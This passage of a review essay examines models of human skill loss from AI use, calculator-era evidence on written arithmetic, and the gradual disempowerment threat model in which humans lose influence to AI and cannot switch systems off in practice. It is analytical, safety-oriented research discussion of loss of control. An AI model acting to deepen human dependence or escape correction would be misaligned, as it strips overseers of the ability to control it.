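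They find that people are often best off with AI of intermediate accuracy, and suggest that regulators could deliberately make its advice less precise. They describe their analysis as "purely theoretical". They assume that people are identical, that each generation makes a single choice, and that AI adds nothing to general knowledge.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins disputes the assumption about generations. Robbins argues that real populations include older experts who work to pass on knowledge without needing the private reward that AI removes. Even a few of them would keep adding to X, so it could no longer settle at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result when they let AI itself generate new general knowledge, as it can in fields such as theorem-proving where a computer can check the answer.

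Robbins's objection is a good argument against total collapse, but a weaker one against a large loss. In the version of the model with AI-generated knowledge, shared knowledge settles above zero, but it settles at a lower level when personal advice is more accurate. And if fewer young people reach expert level, the supply of experts will still shrink, a few decades later, as older experts retire without enough successors.

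### Going back to unaided work

The cohort model also leaves out whether people would return to working unaided if a tool lost its advantage. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, gives each person a skill s between 0 and 1, which changes according to how they work:

without AI: ds/dt = λ_H · (1 − s)

with AI: ds/dt = −λ_A · s

The equation for AI users produces the same steady exponential loss as the cohort model, with λ_A in place of δ. A person earns s by working alone or a fixed amount V by working with AI. People occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever earns more.

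In a population of experts, AI spreads only if V is greater than 1, the value of expert work. Now suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that the skill has gone. Someone who gives up AI starts with no skill, earns little until it returns, and may go back to AI before anyone follows. Unaided work spreads only if each such person wins over more than one other before giving up, much as an infection spreads only if each case causes more than one new one. When earnings have only a weak influence on whom people copy, this requires:

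V < ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = 2λ_H/λ_R

λ_R is how often people reconsider how they work. If ρ is 0.4, the threshold is about 0.29. So experts would never take up an AI worth 0.6 of their own output, but people who already depended on it would not give it up.

The threshold depends on the speed of relearning but not on the speed of forgetting, λ_A, which suggests that retraining would do more to make a return possible than slowing the original loss. The speed of forgetting affects how easily people become trapped. Lambiotte simulated a temporary boost, such as a period of low prices, that raised V from 0.6 to 1.2, with a few people switching at random. Every simulated population went back to unaided work after a boost of 15 time units, and none did after a boost of 17. If people reconsider about once a week, 17 units is about four months, but the time unit is illustrative.

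Average skill can also mislead a forecaster. In another set of simulations, every population started with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, yet some returned to unaided work and others ended with everybody using AI. The skill of people still working alone counted about three times as much as the skill of AI users. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a model in which more AI assistance can lower long-run productivity because people make less effort and build less skill. In that model, a population can also split into highly skilled and unskilled groups, which average skill would not show.

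Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and accepts that real people are neither identical nor equally likely to meet one another. A larger problem is that people in the model change only at random or by copying others, whereas the Finnish accountants went back to spreadsheets because managers removed their software, and English schools changed course because ministers told them to. In the model, people who have lost a skill also relearn it no faster than beginners, which is probably too pessimistic for those who once knew it well.

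Jolakoski and colleagues also find a tipping point. In their model of reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge, human ability no longer has a stable level if AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough. They call irreversible decline an open hypothesis. The same caution should apply to every model with a tipping point, because the tipping point comes from feedback loops that the modelers built in. The Dutch and French school records look less dramatic because the losses stopped or paused.

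### Keeping workers as a fallback

Employers can choose how much practice their staff get. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, analyse a firm whose AI does better than its workers when it functions but fails with probability π. The firm decides h, the share of the workflow that passes through a worker. Workers lose skill at a rate γ when they leave the job to AI, and gain it at a rate φ when they stay involved. They learn best from a system that mostly works but sometimes fails. A worker's skill holds steady when:

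h = γ/(φπ + γ)

In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. With these values, a worker must handle 57% of the workflow if AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. These results quantify Bainbridge's observation that more reliable machines leave operators with less practice.

The firm has the opposite incentive, because involving the worker lowers output today and a worker who can take over is worth less when the AI rarely fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm's decision depends on how often the AI will fail in future, not on how good its work will be when it functions. Such a firm keeps its least skilled workers most involved, because they are the cheapest to train to a useful standard. If workers can move to jobs that teach them more, firms may instead invest in the most skilled workers to attract them.

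Singh and colleagues assume that wages for a given level of skill are the same everywhere, although they report similar results when firms can also offer bonuses. They follow the firm for only two periods, too short for a generation of workers to retire. Their most questionable assumption is that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, which excludes Bainbridge's main concern, experts who become rusty. Everyone else loses skill in proportion to how far they fall short of the AI. This implies that the same idle worker would forget faster if the AI were better, and it is hard to see why.

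### A forecast made in 1980

In 1980, the hardest part of applying the cohort model to written division would have been estimating b, the share of newcomers who would learn it. Classroom trials suggested that calculators did no harm, which implied no change from 80%. But schools were also dropping square roots by hand and logarithm tables. If written division followed, b would be near zero, and the share of adults who could do it would fall to 40% by 2005, even if nobody forgot it.

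The outcomes lay between these extremes and differed by country. Dutch scores had fallen by 1.25 standard deviations by 2004. If scores follow a normal curve, a fall of that size cuts the share of pupils who meet a standard from 80% to about 34%. The French loss by 2017 implies a drop from 80% to between 29% and 36%, while English pupils' whole-number arithmetic showed no clear loss after about two decades. A forecast halfway between no loss and a large one would have been wrong for every country. Separate forecasts for the different decisions schools might make would have been more useful.

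Even with the right value of b, a forecast for the Netherlands would have shown the loss too early. Setting b to 34% from 1980 gives 52% of adults with the skill by 2010. But Dutch skill fell gradually after 1987, and twelve-year-olds take about six years to become adults. The pupils tested between 1987 and 2004 made up about a third of adults in 2010 and, if the fall was steady, were on average 23 points below the old level. That puts the share of adults with the skill at about 72%. This figure is calculated, because nobody tested adults on the same problems.

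The five conditions for keeping a skill would have helped a forecaster in 1980 only if the forecaster had updated them later, because Dutch and English schools differed little in 1980 and the Dutch plan to give written methods less time dates from 1984. The forecaster would also have overestimated forgetting by borrowing a rate from laboratory studies. At that rate (δ = 0.64 per year), only 4% of skilled adults would still be able to divide on paper five years after getting a calculator. The algebra study that suggests much slower forgetting was not published until 1991.

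Experts of the time did make predictions, but they are hard to score. Richard Anderson's 1982 prediction about long division gave no date and no share of people who would still be able to do it on paper. Recent expectations about AI have the same problem. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Boston Consulting Group in which about half of business leaders already saw deskilling and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. The survey shows how widespread the worry is, but "a real threat" is too vague to score, and business leaders rarely test their staff without AI.

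A checkable forecast would name a task, an age group and a year. For example, it might give the share of 18-year-olds in 2036 who can work out 544 ÷ 34 on paper, with one figure if schools keep their current teaching time and another if they halve it. Testing 18-year-olds would show within a few years which figure was closer, long before the adult average changed much.

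## What skill loss would mean for gradual human disempowerment

Even with an accurate forecast of how many adults will be able to divide on paper, we would not know what a country loses when they can't. The largest loss anyone has proposed is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence to AI step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents the argument for it, in which lost skills are only a supporting point.

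### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly deliver what people want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and pass on ideas, which gives whoever runs the systems a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

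In the economy, for example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they earn wages. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

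States also depend on people. Governments that tax their citizens' income collect more when those citizens are productive, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, already need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing might need its citizens even less. Harmful cultural beliefs have had a natural limit, because those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, accepts that this limit would stop applying once AI made human labour obsolete.

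Disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from each other. Fixing one system can also weaken another. If a government responds to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income, citizens can buy things again. But they then depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up prosperous but without influence or, at worst, unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They believe the loss of influence could be irreversible.

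The argument is about incentives and rests on historical parallels and economic reasoning, not measurements. It also assumes that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. If people remained necessary in enough roles, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

### Where lost skills come in

People could lose influence in this way without losing any skills. An accountant who is as skilled as ever still loses bargaining power when clients can buy the same work from an AI system for less. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, drew a comparison with the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and not because they had become worse at running estates. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling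 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a path in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to meet their basic needs, and no step involves a loss of skill.

Lost skills would mainly make gradual disempowerment harder to notice, check and undo. The Finnish accountants, for example, did not notice when their new system left out a step that the old one had done automatically. Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling the most visible way in which AI can damage learning, because people start to do worse on assessments they used to pass. That may be true in medical training, which has regular assessments, but nobody was testing the accountants.

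*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how hard it is to undo a decision to rely on AI. An organisation may still have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system but be unable to do so in practice because it has no other way of doing the work. The Finnish firm replaced its software easily, but its staff needed about two years to recover much of their skill. A hospital could not wait that long, so its managers might leave a system running even after they had stopped trusting it.

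Skills can also decline before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people for it, and students choose other subjects. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary, even if the expectation was too optimistic. Cheap calculators may have had a similar indirect effect on written division in the Netherlands.

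### Writers who give skill a larger part

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that is far more capable than people and acts entirely in their interests. Rejecting its advice would bring worse results, so people would hand over one decision after another, including whom to date and how to vote, until they could no longer decide well alone. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over another adult's affairs, citing the one the singer Britney Spears lived under from 2008 to 2021.

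The Spears example illustrates loss of control better than loss of skill. She went on touring and choreographing dances during those years, so it was a court order that kept her dependent. Krook nevertheless treats the thirteen years as a sign that humanity might take a long time to regain its skills. The evidence that AI weakens judgement in general is also thin. Krook cites a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 319 knowledge workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But they may have trusted it with work that needed less thought.

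Krook's argument implies that if people stop checking tools that work well, as the accountants did, making AI more trustworthy would not protect their skills and could speed up the loss.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI safety researchers neglect deskilling. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers presented at leading AI conferences in 2025. Only 10 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health, and none with deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, but the subject has clearly had little attention at these conferences. They are mainly concerned with harm to people's thinking and mental health, and they accept that calculators did little or no damage to adults who already knew arithmetic. They are too confident that the Polish colonoscopy study shows AI substantially reduced doctors' ability, because changes in patients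 and workload could also explain the result.

Liu and colleagues go further, describing their trials, in which people solved fewer problems unaided after a short session with an AI assistant, as "cognitive evidence" for gradual disempowerment. They suggest that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take seconds, so unaided work feels harder and asking for help becomes more tempting each time. The trials were too short to show whether this effect builds up over years, and they did not measure wages, political influence or anything else that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

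*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects individual chatbot use with the wider hypothesis more directly. By its definition, deferring to AI disempowers people only when it has certain effects, such as giving them a distorted picture of reality or leading them to value judgements that are not authentically their own. If people working with AI were disempowered in this way and outcompeted people working alone, more and more important work would express values that people don't hold. This kind of disempowerment could affect even experts who had kept their skills.

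### Arithmetic and the skills that give people control

Written arithmetic skills fell by more than a standard deviation in the Netherlands and France, but the Dutch and French public did not evidently lose power as a result. This is good evidence that a population can lose a mental skill on a large scale without becoming disempowered. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because few people ever exercised power by doing long division. A better guide would be what happens to the skills people use to control the systems around them.

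One of these is judging a tool's output. Checking a calculator's answer takes much less skill than working it out by hand. Someone who sees 160 as the answer to 544 ÷ 34 can round the problem to 540 ÷ 30, get 18, and know that the display is wrong. Dutch pupils became much better at estimation while their written division declined, so they may have become better at catching large errors, though this kind of rounding would not show them that an answer of 18 was wrong.

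Many tasks that people give to AI can't be checked without much of the skill needed to do them. To notice that a contract lacks an important clause, for example, a lawyer has to know what the contract should contain. In the last round of the German survey by Hümmer and colleagues, participants' use of AI for difficult problems reached 74%, but their confidence in checking its answers to complex problems was only 59%. Hümmer and colleagues concluded that participants' skills were eroding. The survey was small and measured confidence instead of skill, so perhaps participants had only become more realistic. Either way, some of them were probably relying on answers they did not feel able to check.

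In essential services such as medicine, payments and logistics, the relevant skill belongs to an organisation. The organisation needs enough trained people, with procedures and equipment they have used before, to keep a reduced service going. How quickly the service fails also matters. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a single large sell order and the high-frequency trading algorithms that followed it triggered a fall in American share prices that briefly erased almost $1 trillion in value. Chin cites this as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the move to automated trading had taken years. But prices recovered in less than half an hour, and more skilled human traders could hardly have taken over in that time. Manual skill is a useful fallback for a service that can run slowly for a while, such as tax collection, or one where a trained person is already at the controls, such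 as flying.

Governing depends on officials who can draft a law or question an adviser, and on citizens who can follow what the government is doing. Politicians might still make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that laws could become too complex for people to follow if AI systems drafted and interpreted them. People would then lose control because laws had become harder to read, even if their reading skills had not declined. Assessments that repeat the same questions each time would not detect this.

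The ability to train successors is probably the most important skill to keep, because without it the other skills can't be restored. Suppose employers in a profession of 10,000 people, evenly spread over 40-year careers, stop hiring beginners because AI does the junior work. After 20 years 5,000 people are left, and after 30 years 2,500. Suppose also that each member can train one newcomer at a time, training takes five years, and newcomers can teach as soon as they qualify. If employers start hiring again after 20 years, the profession returns to full size within ten years. If they wait 30 years, this takes about 15. After 40 years nobody who can teach is left. Tsim and colleagues point out that deskilling has a straightforward remedy in principle, which is to bring back the practice that AI displaced, but this helps only people who once had the skill.

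### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out most of the ways societies respond to threatening technology. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and, similarly, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, feedback only makes the danger worse and the public is largely passive. Yet people have often organised against new machines. English textile workers called Luddites attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules to protect them from AI in 2023.

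Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent disempowerment. People who expect powerful AI could change the course of events by restricting it. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", which could come before the expected technical breakthrough.

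The history of calculators partly supports this, since ministers, teachers and parents in different countries resisted the new tools or teaching methods. Their corrections were slow and did not always restore the lost skill. They were possible because people could campaign against calculators without using them. People might find it harder to organise against AI if they depended on it for their news, their income and their contact with officials.

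It is a little unfair to say that Kulveit and colleagues allowed only for feedback that makes things worse. They considered whether different parts of society could correct each other, and answered that the correcting parts would be weakening too. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares the usual reassurances to a shell game, in which the problem keeps moving: the state will regulate the economy, culture will influence the state, and economic power will shape culture. Each reassurance is reasonable, but they fail together if the economy, the state and culture all depend less on people. A screenwriters' strike, for example, puts pressure on studios only while studios need screenwriters.

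Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it, and that people may not escape this technological trap just because they escaped earlier ones. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing and whether people will push back while their work and votes still count. Jedlička's criticisms make a smooth worldwide decline less likely, but a severe decline in some countries remains plausible. Skill affects how long people can wait before pushing back. A country could change course late if its people could still run its services without AI; otherwise, it would have to act before becoming dependent.

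### What safeguards have achieved so far

A licence examination helped keep star navigation alive in the merchant marine, which is an encouraging precedent for examinations without AI. The Dutch and French surveys recorded a decline but did not prevent it, and the effect of England's calculator ban is still unknown. Professional licences are therefore a better model than national surveys. Testing doctors or engineers only when they entered the profession would show whether they had acquired the skills, but they would need to be tested again later to show whether they had lost them.

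Required manual practice has worked best in aviation, though only for the skills that pilots practise, such as flying by hand. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability, whereas recovery is extremely slow once capability has nearly gone. The 20% comes from the model's assumptions, and no employer has tested it. The model by Singh and colleagues implies a share of 86% if AI fails 10% of the time, but that is for keeping all of a skill. Neither figure is a sound basis for a legal quota. Employers could also meet a quota by leaving people the easiest fifth of the work.

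Reserve staff have hardly any track record. The Navy and the Finnish firm could turn to outsiders who happened to have kept the skill they needed, but if a whole industry gave up the same skill at once, it would have nobody to turn to.

Regular drills would show whether a human reserve could take over from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends tested procedures for switching away from AI, along with independent fallback systems and retained expertise. Researchers tested airline pilots in a similar way, by switching off one system at a time, whereas the Finnish firm discovered its weakness only through complaints. A hospital or ministry could do a small part of its work without AI for one day each year and record which steps failed.

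Developers could also change the AI itself. In the Turkish trial, students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers avoided the loss of learning. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose assistants that ask users questions, make them reflect and sometimes encourage them to stop using the assistant, but see no obvious economic reason for companies to build them. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be only "band-aids", because AI makes it so tempting to hand over work. Users who find it tiresome to be asked questions can also switch to an assistant that gives answers.

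All of these safeguards cost money, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Firms gain more by evading costlier limits, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind others. Aviation is a more promising example because a regulator's rules on pilots' recent practice apply to all competing airlines, so none gains an advantage by skipping the practice. Agreement would be much harder between rival states that saw AI as a source of military and economic power.

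Even a perfect reserve of skilled people would solve only part of the problem. Trained staff could run a tax office again after its AI failed, but their skill would not make the government need citizens' taxes or employers need citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors, but people in subsidised jobs would depend on the state in much the way the researchers warn about. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, but they admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
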